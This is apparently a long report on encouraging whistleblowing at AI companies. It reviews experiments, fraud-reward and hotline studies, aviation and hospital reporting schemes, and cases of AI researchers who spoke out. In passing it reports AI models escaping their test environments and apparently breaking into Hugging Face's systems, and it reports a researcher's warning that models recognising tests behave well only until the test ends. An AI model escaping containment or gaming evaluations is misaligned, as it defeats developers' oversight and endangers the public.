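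Schmolke and Utikal tested rewards for reporting, fines for staying silent, and a plain command to report. All three increased reporting, and fines had the strongest effect. A command costs almost nothing, and an AI company could easily write one into its staff rules, requiring employees to report certain test results. Fines would be harder to use outside a laboratory, because someone would have to prove that the employee knew about the danger. They might also discourage employees from looking closely at troubling results, much as compulsory disclosure can discourage a company from testing.

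These experiments are good evidence that money makes people more likely to report, but they can't show how large a reward would have to be, because participants win or lose only small amounts in an afternoon. In the earlier example of an AI employee with $3 million in unvested equity, the expected cost of speaking was $2.5 million. If that employee had a one-in-ten chance of a reward, the reward would have to be $25 million to cover the cost by itself.

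In the experiment by Butler and colleagues, a manager who was reported also always paid the penalty. An employee at an AI company may be almost certain that nobody will act on a report. The experiment therefore leaves out what may be the largest obstacle to speaking up, and a reward that works in the laboratory could fail in a company whose board ignores reports.

Paying people to report can also backfire. Fiorin's *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing* describes a field experiment in which employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education could confidentially report absent colleagues. Some were offered money for each absence they reported. Some were also given examples of the penalties that absentees might face, which made the reports seem more consequential. Fiorin concluded that a moral aversion to being paid for harming others can reverse the effect of a reward. An AI employee who reports a danger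 to a regulator accuses the company more than a colleague, but colleagues also lose money if the share price falls.

A reward that benefits someone else might avoid this problem. Kelly, Lennard and Tian found that such prosocial rewards made whistleblowing more likely than no reward did, and motivated people no less than cash. They found only weak evidence that this happens because a prosocial reward makes whistleblowing seem more moral. AI employees who already have large shareholdings may find a payment to a cause they care about more attractive than additional money, but a laboratory result alone can't establish that.

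Krügel and Uhl (2023), in *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire*, warn against setting up a reporting channel without adequate penalties for misconduct. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires many companies to provide an anonymous channel, but that requirement does not guarantee that anyone will act on the reports.

### Protection and public approval

Some laboratory experiments test amnesty, which protects people who took part in wrongdoing and then report it. Butler and colleagues summarise experiments in which participants played firms and officials who could exchange bribes for illegal services. Amnesty combined with rewards strongly deterred bribery when the two sides met only once, but had a limited effect when they dealt with each other repeatedly. Other experiments found similar results with amnesty alone.

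Amnesty could help an AI engineer who worked on a flawed safeguard and fears being blamed for it. But engineers and managers often work together for years, so the repeated version of the experiment is a better comparison. Amnesty also does not stop an employer from retaliating. Protection in the laboratory is unusually reliable because the rules of the experiment enforce it at once, whereas an employee who relies on a whistleblower law may have to wait years for a court to decide whether it applies.

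Butler and colleagues also tested whether employees cared what strangers thought of them. In some versions, members of the public could send a smiling or frowning face to an employee who had reported. The researchers varied whether the public knew that the manager's conduct had cost them money. The prospect of being judged made employees more likely to report when the public knew this, and less likely when it did not. Rewards did not substantially weaken the effect of expected approval, so there was little support for the worry that paying people to report makes them seem mercenary.

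Butler and colleagues note that many people see Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War in 1971, as a hero, while opinion about Edward Snowden is much more divided. They suggest that the harm of the war was easier to see than the diffuse harm Snowden exposed.

An unpublished AI test result is mostly like the case in which the public does not know, because no accident has happened and few outsiders can judge whether one was likely. This evidence suggests that an employee with such a result would be more willing to report it confidentially than in public. After a visible accident, publicity might encourage people to come forward. However, a stranger's frowning face is a very mild form of disapproval, and the audience for a real warning includes future employers.

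### Credibility after a warning

Scientists often worry that they will seem less objective if they campaign. The communication researcher John Kotcher and colleagues tested this in 2017 with a national sample of Americans. Each participant read one of six statements by a climate scientist, which ranged from plain information to support for a specific policy. Readers found him highly credible in five of the six versions. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations, and not when he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power stations.

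Backing a specific policy therefore did not by itself harm him. Perhaps readers objected to nuclear power itself, or did not expect a climate scientist to recommend it. The result suggests that AI researchers can describe a danger, or ask for some action against it, without losing much public trust, but that calling for a particular unpopular measure is riskier. The comparison is imperfect because the climate scientist was not criticising his own employer's product. Sceptics who think AI companies exaggerate danger to sell their products may also distrust the companies' employees.

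Colleagues' opinions may matter more to a researcher's career than the public's, because colleagues decide whom to hire and whose work to support. Dungan and colleagues cite several studies in which people who had done something morally questionable denigrated those who spoke out against it. An AI whistleblower's former colleagues may react as Roger Boisjoly's did if they helped build the system, even when outsiders find the warning convincing.

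The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit organisation that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed American adults about whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety. One in five trusted nobody. The sources people trusted included AI researchers at universities and nonprofit organisations, international bodies and independent technology journalists. The institute has a stake in the subject, and trust in a type of speaker only roughly predicts how people would receive a warning. If the pattern holds, an AI employee might gain credibility by moving to a university before speaking up, but would lose access to new test results.

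## What rewards, protection and reporting systems have achieved

Governments, companies and professions have tried to get people to report wrongdoing and mistakes by paying for information, forbidding retaliation, running hotlines or promising not to punish people who admit an error. Researchers have studied these schemes through court records, regulators' files and company data. Most of the evidence is about fraud, workplace injuries, aviation and medicine.

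### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied who first exposes large corporate frauds. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004 and narrowed them to 216 by keeping only those against large American companies and removing weak cases, such as those dismissed or settled for less than $3 million. For each case, they read about 800 news articles to find out who set off the events that exposed the fraud. They credit the exposure of Enron, for example, to the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, and not to Sherron Watkins, whom the press called the Enron whistleblower. Companies almost always settled without admitting wrongdoing, so strictly speaking these are alleged frauds.

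Employees accounted for 17 per cent of the exposures, more than any other group. Auditors accounted for 10 per cent and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, for 7 per cent. The employees' share may be too low, because insiders could have secretly tipped off some of the journalists and investors who got the credit.

Dyck and colleagues examined 27 cases in which an employee exposed a fraud. Ten of the employees hid their identities. Of the 17 whose names became public, 14 said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. A lawyer for James Bingham, who reported fraud at Xerox, said "he'll never get a job in Corporate America again". This is a small sample, and these employees had exposed fraud at some of the largest companies in the country.

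Some of these employees had a chance of a large reward under the False Claims Act, a US law. It lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government and keep 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers. Three employees in the sample received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. These rewards are most often available in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare and 14 per cent in other industries.

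The gap remained after Dyck and colleagues accounted for regulation and the number of management layers in each industry's companies. They also found that a smaller share of lawsuits in healthcare was frivolous. But healthcare may differ from other industries in ways they did not measure. The percentages also cover only discovered frauds, so the employees' share would look high if auditors and journalists were bad at spotting healthcare fraud.

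A duty to look for fraud may have helped as well. In October 2002 a new American auditing standard gave accountants more responsibility for detecting fraud, and the share of fraud cases that auditors exposed rose from 6 to 24 per cent. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had collapsed over its work for Enron a few months earlier, which must also have frightened auditors. They had little other reason to expose fraud, since those who did were more likely to lose the client and did not attract noticeably more new ones. Outside evaluators who depend on AI developers for work have a similar conflict of interest, and an explicit duty to report might give them some protection.

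Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the employee protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had any effect, but their data ended only two years after the act passed.

Whistleblowers may also strengthen the government's case. ASU News' *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017) describes a study in which companies paid penalties of $30.5 million when a whistleblower was involved and $8.7 million when none was. The researchers urged caution because the figures are heavily skewed. People may also be more willing to report the worst frauds, which would have brought larger penalties anyway.

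### Larger rewards and weak claims

Critics fear that rewards attract people with weak claims and encourage employees to go to the government without first telling the company. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, tested both objections using 5,138 lawsuits that whistleblowers filed under the False Claims Act between 1994 and 2012.

The 94 federal district courts in the United States are grouped into 12 circuits, each with an appeals court whose decisions bind the district courts below it. In 1994, 2002 and 2007, three of these appeals courts issued rulings that increased what a whistleblower could expect to receive. The 2002 ruling, for example, allowed damages to exceed the amount in the original complaint. Dey and colleagues compared changes in the affected districts with those in other districts over the same period. This is a much better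 test than comparing industries, because a district's employers and employees do not suddenly change when an appeals court rules.

The extra money led to 6.9 per cent more lawsuits in the affected districts. An average district had about three a year, so this amounts to roughly one extra lawsuit per district every five years.

The Department of Justice investigates each claim in secret before deciding whether to join the lawsuit. With larger rewards, its investigations became 36.5 per cent longer. The share of lawsuits that it joined rose by about 3 per cent, as did the share that ended in a settlement. This suggests that larger rewards did not mainly attract weak claims, which the department would probably have dismissed quickly.

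The last two results are less convincing than they look. The 1994 decision gave whistleblowers and companies in one circuit more freedom to settle without the department's consent, so settlements might have risen there even if the claims were no better. It also gave the department a reason to join more cases so it could monitor those settlements. To check whether the department had simply become more active, Dey and colleagues looked at lawsuits it had started without a whistleblower. The effects were significantly larger in the whistleblowers' lawsuits, which suggests that the rewards mattered.

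Fewer than 30 per cent of the lawsuits with available court documents ended in a settlement. Larger rewards did not lower the overall quality of claims, but most claims failed even when rewards were smaller. Whoever runs a reward programme therefore has to pay people to sort through the claims.

The share of whistleblowers who first raised the problem internally was about the same after the decisions as before, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a large fall. This is evidence against the objection that employees would bypass the company. They seem to have still gone to their managers first, but to have been somewhat more willing to sue when that failed.

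### What happened to the people who sued

Dey and colleagues also read the complaints of 897 employees who had reported the problem inside the company before suing. Sixty per cent said the company had ignored their report, and only 6 per cent said it had opened an investigation. Thirty-seven per cent said the company had fired them, 16 per cent described harassment, and only about a fifth reported no retaliation. These accounts come from people suing their employers, and the sample leaves out employees who had no reason to sue because their company fixed the problem.

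Their later careers were better than Bingham's lawyer would have predicted. Dey and colleagues found 89 of the whistleblowers on a professional networking site. On average, they found a new job after about a year. The next job was as good or better for 52 per cent and worse for 10 per cent, while 21 per cent became self-employed. However, people whose careers collapsed may be less likely to keep a profile on such a site.

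A larger comparison matched whistleblowers with colleagues of the same sex and similar age who had held similar positions at the same company. The whistleblowers' annual income was 7.3 to 8.6 per cent lower over the next ten years, a loss of $5,500 to $6,500 a year. The true loss could easily be larger, because Dey and colleagues used the median income of each person's neighbourhood rather than the person's actual pay. An employee who lost a job but stayed in the same house would appear to have lost almost nothing.

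They compared this loss with an expected reward of about $140,000, calculated by multiplying the share of lawsuits that settle (18.5 per cent) by the average settlement ($3.8 million) and the whistleblower's share (about 20 per cent). On these figures, more than four in five whistleblowers receive nothing, while the rest receive an average of $760,000, typically about four years after filing. An employee with savings might accept those odds, but someone who needs next month's salary probably could not.

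The rewards are also far too small to offset what most employees of frontier AI companies could lose by speaking. In the earlier example, the expected cost of speaking was $2.5 million, about 18 times the average reward under the False Claims Act.

### Making dismissal less costly

Governments can also reduce what employees lose if they are dismissed. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that when unemployment benefits rose sharply in the United States, employees sent more complaints about workplace safety to the regulator. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the extra complaints were justified.

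These benefit increases were unrelated to whistleblowing, so they are a useful test of whether the fear of losing a job keeps people quiet. Complaints rose mainly at companies where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations or weak internal controls. If workplaces had just become more dangerous when benefits rose, complaints should have increased at well-run companies too.

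A seminar version of the study, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimated that a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9 per cent. This is an extrapolation, because more generous benefits reduce the harm of a dismissal without preventing it, and no law prevents every dismissal. The estimate still suggests that many employees who know about a hazard would stay silent even if their jobs were safe.

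Legal protection can save lives, at least in factories and on building sites. American employers can usually dismiss people for almost any reason, but many states adopted an exception that forbids firing employees for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, found that the exception substantially reduced injuries. They attribute 14 per cent of the fall in the fatal injury rate between 1979 and 1994 to the exception. Part of this effect may come from injured employees feeling free to claim compensation, which makes accidents more expensive for employers.

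This result is more encouraging than the one for Sarbanes-Oxley. One reason may be that an unguarded machine endangers employees and an inspector can see it. Accounting fraud mostly harms strangers and takes months to prove, and a dangerous AI model is more like fraud in both respects.

Unemployment benefits of a few hundred dollars a week would make little difference to a well-paid AI researcher. A closer equivalent would be a contract that let employees keep their unvested equity if the company fired them after they reported a danger. In the earlier example, that would cut the expected cost of speaking to $700,000. Companies would worry that employees about to be fired for poor work would file reports to keep their shares, so someone independent would have to judge whether each report was made in good faith.

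### Company hotlines

Companies rarely let outsiders see what employees report through the hotlines that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses records of nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed American companies. The records came from NAVEX Global, which sells hotline systems, and included the type of each report and what management did with it, but not what employees had written.

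More than half of the reports (54.9 per cent) were about harassment, discrimination and other personnel matters. Workplace safety made up 8.1 per cent, and accounting, the reason the law requires hotlines, made up only 0.7 per cent. If an AI company added concerns about its models to a general hotline, those concerns would probably make up a similarly small share. Someone who understood the technology would have to pick them out from thousands of other complaints.

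Companies with more reports later had fewer lawsuits and government fines, and they paid less. A summary of an earlier version of the study, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), compares companies that differ by one standard deviation in hotline use. That is roughly the gap between an average company and one in the top sixth. Over the following three years, the company with the busier hotline had 6.9 per cent fewer important lawsuits, and its settlements cost 20.4 per cent less in total.

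Stubben and Welch suggest that managers used the reports to fix problems before they reached court. Well-run companies may also both encourage reports and attract fewer lawsuits, in which case increasing hotline use would achieve little. The study does not establish which explanation is right, but its findings are evidence against the common assumption that many reports are a sign of a bad company. A silent hotline should therefore not reassure an AI company's board, especially since companies with weaker corporate governance tended to use theirs less.

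The share of internal reports that were about accounting fell after 2010, when Congress introduced rewards for people who report to the SEC. The rewards may have drawn some employees away from internal channels, contrary to what Dey and colleagues found for the False Claims Act. But this is weak evidence, because the share would also fall if employees began to report more harassment.

Some hotlines do not work. Dey and colleagues cite research by Eugene Soltes, who found obstacles to reporting at 20 per cent of 250 companies, including wrong phone numbers and broken websites. In their own sample of lawsuits, very few of the employees had used a hotline before suing. Most who reported internally had gone to their direct supervisor or to top management. People whose hotline reports led to a solution would not appear in this sample, so it does not show that hotlines fail. An AI company could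 easily test its own hotline by submitting a fictitious report and seeing who responds.

### Thirty famous cases and a plan for an AI office

Beri and Baker studied individual whistleblowers to design a government office that would receive and investigate reports about AI companies. Their 30 cases spanned 15 industries and ran from 1978 to 2020. They came from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group that supports whistleblowers. Beri spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news articles and academic work.

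The record often did not show what had made each whistleblower hesitate. Where it was clear enough to judge, 13 of 18 whistleblowers had feared retaliation, 14 of 21 had faced social pressure, and 12 of 17 had doubted that anyone would act. Doubt was about as common as fear. All of these people spoke up anyway, so the figures cannot show which obstacle stops others from speaking.

At least a third of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied had a grudge as well as any moral reason for speaking. An office that dismissed reports from resentful employees would therefore miss many good ones. Only four whistleblowers sought anonymity, and two of them were later identified. Beri and Baker think the number is low partly because named people make better news stories and so were more likely to appear on their lists, and partly because many whistleblowers were in distress when they had to decide.

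In the cases where wrongdoing was continuing and had a known end, it lasted a median of three years. Most whistleblowers first reported it within a year of discovering it. That would be slow for AI, where a company may have replaced a dangerous model before an investigation begins.

Beri and Baker recommend that the AI office pay whistleblowers a share of any fine, perhaps more than the 10 to 30 per cent that the SEC pays, because AI employees have so much to lose. They would keep the share below 100 per cent so that a company and an employee could not arrange a violation and split the profit. They also want fines large enough to outweigh the gains from breaking the law, a ban on retaliation, and witness protection for people threatened with violence, as at least four of their 30 were. They think employees should be able to report anonymously through a lawyer or a secure website. Their remaining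 recommendations concern staff, publicity, public endorsements and an advice service for people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation.

Only four people in the 30 cases reported through a process that could have paid them, so the cases provide little evidence about rewards. Beri and Baker base their recommendation of rewards on laboratory and theoretical work. The case for enough staff is stronger. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. These figures don't give a success rate, because awards often come years after a tip. Critics say a team of 30 to 50 people cannot read so many tips properly.

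### Inviting people to admit mistakes

Rewards and bans on retaliation are meant for people who want to report someone else's wrongdoing. Aviation and medicine have tried asking people to report their own mistakes.

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at other airlines. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set up a national reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the work to the space agency NASA, which had no power to punish them. The programme became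 the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic who has made or seen a mistake can report it to NASA. NASA's analysts may phone for details, and they remove anything that identifies the person before sharing the report. The FAA has agreed not to use these reports to punish people. If it learns of a violation in another way, it normally waives the penalty for someone who reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

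Aviation workers have sent more than a million reports, which is good evidence that many people will admit mistakes when they trust the recipient. It is much harder to establish how much safer the reporting system has made flying. Accidents have become far rarer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved, and nobody knows what the accident rate in the United States would have been without the system. The number of reports is also a poor guide to the number of mistakes, because nobody knows how many go unreported.

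The University of Michigan's hospitals took a similar approach with patients. Hospitals had traditionally said little after a medical error because their lawyers feared that an admission would help the patient sue. From 2001, Michigan investigated suspected errors, told patients what it had found, and apologised and offered compensation when its care had been at fault. When it believed the care had been reasonable, it explained why and defended itself in court if necessary.

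Patients then brought fewer claims and fewer lawsuits, and cases took less time to resolve. These results compare only the years before and after the change, without a similar group of hospitals that kept the old policy. Malpractice claims also fell across the state of Michigan in the later years, so the programme may explain only part of the improvement. Still, the results are evidence against the lawyers' fear that candour would bring a surge of lawsuits. Michigan could act more easily than many hospitals because it employed its doctors and insured itself, so it did not need an outside insurer's permission to apologise.

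### Which features could work for AI

Fraud breaks a clear law, and the government can pay the person who reported it out of the money it recovers. An employee who thinks next year's model will be uncontrollable can't point to any money to recover, and may not know for years whether the fear was justified.

Even when an AI company has clearly broken a rule, the fine would have to be very large for the reward to cover what the employee stands to lose. The table shows the fine needed to give the employee in the earlier example an expected reward of $2.5 million.

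| Chance that the report leads to a fine | Fine needed if the employee receives 10% | Fine needed if the employee receives 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $250 million | $83 million |
| 25% | $100 million | $33 million |
| 50% | $50 million | $17 million |

A law that capped fines at a few million dollars could not support rewards on this scale. A government could instead pay a fixed sum for useful information, whether or not it led to a fine, but officials would then have to decide which warnings were useful without a court's verdict. They might pay for alarming predictions that nobody could check.

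Rewards would work better for reports about facts. An employee may be able to prove that a company never ran a test it claimed to have run, or that it released a model despite a result that should have stopped the release under its own policy. These cases resemble fraud because documents can settle them. Limiting rewards to such cases would exclude employees who have only a well-informed fear, but it would also give companies less reason to complain about frivolous claims.

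Aviation's reporting system suits events that have already happened and did little harm. When a model gets out of its test environment, as OpenAI's did in 2026, engineers at other companies would benefit from knowing how it happened, just as other airlines' pilots would have benefited in 1974. An engineer who had set up the environment badly might be more willing to explain the mistake to a neutral body than to a regulator.

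Removing names from reports protects people less in AI than in aviation. Thousands of crews fly similar routes, so any of them could have filed a report about a missed altitude. But if only five people saw an AI test result, their employer can guess who reported it, however carefully an analyst edits the text. The details may also help rivals, so the neutral body might have to publish only the general lesson and give the full report to a few people who could act on it.

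Immunity for AI employees would also have to come from someone other than the regulator. Pilots who report a mistake mainly fear the regulator, which can promise not to punish them, whereas AI employees who report their company's decision to release a model mainly fear the company. A promise of confidentiality like NASA's would help those employees, but a promise of leniency like the FAA's would help only those who had also broken a rule.

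Michigan's policy depends on having a patient to tell. An AI company is in a similar position when its model harms an identifiable person or organisation, such as a business whose systems the model has entered. The company can explain what happened, apologise and pay, which may give the victim less reason to sue. If the danger is a catastrophe that has not happened, there is nobody to compensate yet, and an admission could later help millions of people sue at once. The company's lawyers would therefore have much better reason to advise silence than Michigan's did.

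## AI researchers who spoke out individually

AI has no equivalent of aviation's reporting system, so employees worried about their companies' models have mostly turned to research papers, essays, social media and journalists. Several lost their jobs as a result, though others kept their jobs after saying alarming things.

### Timnit Gebru

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team. In 2020 she and several co-authors, including the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington, wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the kind of system that later powered ChatGPT. They discussed the energy that training consumes, the prejudices that models absorb from internet text, and readers' tendency to assume that fluent writing reflects understanding. The paper relied on published research, so its warning was general, though unusually detailed.

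Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its employees. She replied that she would agree on a date to leave unless Google met certain conditions, such as telling her who had objected. She also sent colleagues an email criticising the company's record on diversity. Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, and cited that email. Gebru says she never resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and had arrived too late for proper review.

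The two accounts agree on most events but differ on whether Gebru's conditions amounted to a resignation, and on whether Google objected to the paper's quality or to its message. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest letter. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for the distrust the episode caused but did not reinstate Gebru. In February 2021 Google also fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, and accused her of moving confidential files outside the company. The paper came out in March and probably reached many more readers than it would have if Google had approved it. Gebru set up her own research institute at the end of that year.

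### Geoffrey Hinton

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, left Google in May 2023, aged 75, after ten years there. He told The New York Times that he partly regretted his life's work. He had once thought that AI smarter than people was at least 30 years away, but no longer did. His warning was about AI in general, and he took care to say that Google had acted responsibly.

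Geoffrey Hinton had little to lose when he left Google in 2023. Google had bought his small company for $44 million in 2013, and he was past the usual retirement age. He said he left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google. Google responded politely that it remained committed to a responsible approach, and in 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics. As far as anyone knows, nobody had threatened him. If a famous and wealthy scientist held back out of consideration for his employer, legal protection would not be enough to make everyone speak freely.

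### Daniel Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo spent two years at OpenAI, mainly forecasting how AI would develop, and announced his resignation in April 2024 on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers. He said he feared that OpenAI was neglecting safety in its hurry to build more capable models. The warning was general and attracted modest attention.

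The following month Kokotajlo revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that permanently forbade them to criticise the company or even to mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, risked losing vested equity. Kokotajlo had refused. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the equity he stood to lose at $1.7 million to $2 million, about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. His refusal left him free to criticise OpenAI, but the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still barred him from publishing its secrets.

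Because the agreement barred employees who signed it from mentioning it, they could not warn colleagues who would face the same choice later, and outsiders could not object to a contract they had never heard of. Only people who refused to sign could safely describe the agreement, and refusing could cost them millions of dollars.

On 17 May Vox published the journalist Kelsey Piper's investigation of the agreements. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. Altman apologised and said he had not known about the provisions, but Vox then reported evidence that he and other senior leaders had approved them. OpenAI told former employees that they could keep their shares, dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit agreement and released most people who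 had already signed. Kokotajlo therefore kept the money, though he had good reason to think he would lose it when he refused to sign.

Other companies came under pressure too. In July 2024 a co-founder of Anthropic said the company had been removing similar terms from its severance agreements since June and would not enforce the old ones. AIWI cites a January 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute that rated companies on whether their contracts let employees report safety concerns. Anthropic scored ten out of ten, OpenAI and Google each scored seven, and Meta and xAI scored zero because they had disclosed no such protection.

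Kokotajlo succeeded partly because he asked for little. OpenAI could drop the clause in a day, would lose almost nothing by doing so, and had no respectable way to defend it. Acting on his warning about the race to build more capable AI would have meant giving up far more, and that warning changed much less.

He also made one of the few specific disclosures about a model. In June 2024 he told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in India without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it.

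### Ryan Beiermeister

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president and safety executive, in January 2026. She had opposed the company's plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT, according to Landymore, who relied on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. She raised her objection internally, and the public learned of it because the newspaper reported her dismissal.

OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and denied any link to her objections. She called the accusation "absolutely false". The dismissal came soon after her objection, but this is weak evidence of retaliation because a senior safety manager objects to something in most months. Evidence from other employees about the alleged discrimination would be more informative, but none is public.

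### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of text. On 8 September 2026 he resigned from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that surpasses people and improves itself.

Coxon accepted that the companies' safety work was real. Stanciuc explains that Coxon nevertheless thought it was inadequate for the pressure it was under, and argued that researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not make such a decision alone. His warning was general and named no test or incident, but it included an insider's account of how his colleagues reasoned.

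By 13 September his posts had 169 million views, 28 times as many as the researcher Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI drew in 2024, according to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. X counts a view each time a post appears, so fewer than 169 million people saw them.

Mills (2026) interviewed Coxon and reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that he gave up his equity to leave. Kanchwala (2026) added in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that his stock options would have vested two months later. Their value is not public, but Anthropic was already preparing to list its shares and did so in November. If he had waited until then, he could have kept the options and issued the same warning. His resignation is therefore hard to explain as a bid for money, and he also said he was leaving the industry altogether.

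Coxon received a warmer response than most people who criticize their employers. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. President Trump dismissed such calls as a "HOAX" that would help China, according to Wright's *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (2026).

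Coxon kept speaking publicly, and on 17 September he gave the television interview that accompanies PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026). On 5 October he told the New York City Council that the leading companies did not know how to stop AI systems from pursuing goals nobody had given them, according to Jamaica Observer's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026). A city council has little power over AI developers, and both companies continued to train more capable models.

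### Evan Hubinger

Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, agreed with Coxon and admitted that the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. He also put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was doing its best, but wrote that it was "not clearly on track" to find a plan, Stanciuc reported.

The post was a general warning, and nobody can check its percentage. But Hubinger ran the research that was supposed to produce a plan, so he was admitting that his own work was behind. A sceptic could reply that a research head who calls the problem unsolved is also arguing for a larger budget.

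Hubinger is not known to have been punished. His chief executive, Dario Amodei, was saying similar things the same week, so the post did not put him in conflict with the company's leaders. It is less clear what would have happened if Hubinger had published the results of a particular test, or if Amodei had been telling investors that the problem was under control.

Daniel Selsam also spoke out while working as a researcher at OpenAI. In September 2026 he warned that models were becoming so aware of their situation that developers were losing the ability to test them, because a model that recognises a test can behave well until it is over. Outside researchers can look for this behaviour in public models, so his argument resembles David Parnas's case against missile defence, which experts could examine without seeing any secrets.

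### David Robinson

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and explained why in The Atlantic in October 2026. He wrote that his former colleagues were smart and hard-working, but that the company had grown by trial and error and was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power stations, where layers of backup stop a single mistake from becoming a disaster (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

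Robinson's essay combined a general warning with a concrete proposal. Its main example, OpenAI's failure to stop its models from escaping during testing, was already public. He gave up his job, but how much equity he lost is not public. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its test systems and working more with outside testers. In the same week, it cancelled the launch of a model that had failed the company's safety tests. That decision suggests some of OpenAI's checks worked, though Robinson could reasonably answer that a nuclear operator would want to find such a fault much earlier.

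### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the same incident, and METR had published a detailed report in late August. Wang co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

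The three safety researchers OpenAI fired had all posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) quotes the company's statement that they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. OpenAI later insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported, but it did not say what any of the three had done.

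Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it had fired him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni had been negotiating with other companies over a promise to keep models' written reasoning readable, so that people can check it for signs of misbehaviour. He said OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations.

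OpenAI told Wang that she had read an executive's email. In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that she had been given access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access, which it failed to do. They say she then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. They also deny that any of them leaked information for a 1 September article about a new OpenAI model whose reasoning might be harder to monitor.

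OpenAI's account and Korbak's could both be true if he told METR things that OpenAI considered confidential and he considered part of the job. Korbak and colleagues concede that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its policies while it went on. The written rules in force at the time and the messages to METR would settle much of the argument, but neither is public. A single investigation may also have found three unrelated breaches, or OpenAI may have gone looking for breaches by people it already distrusted.

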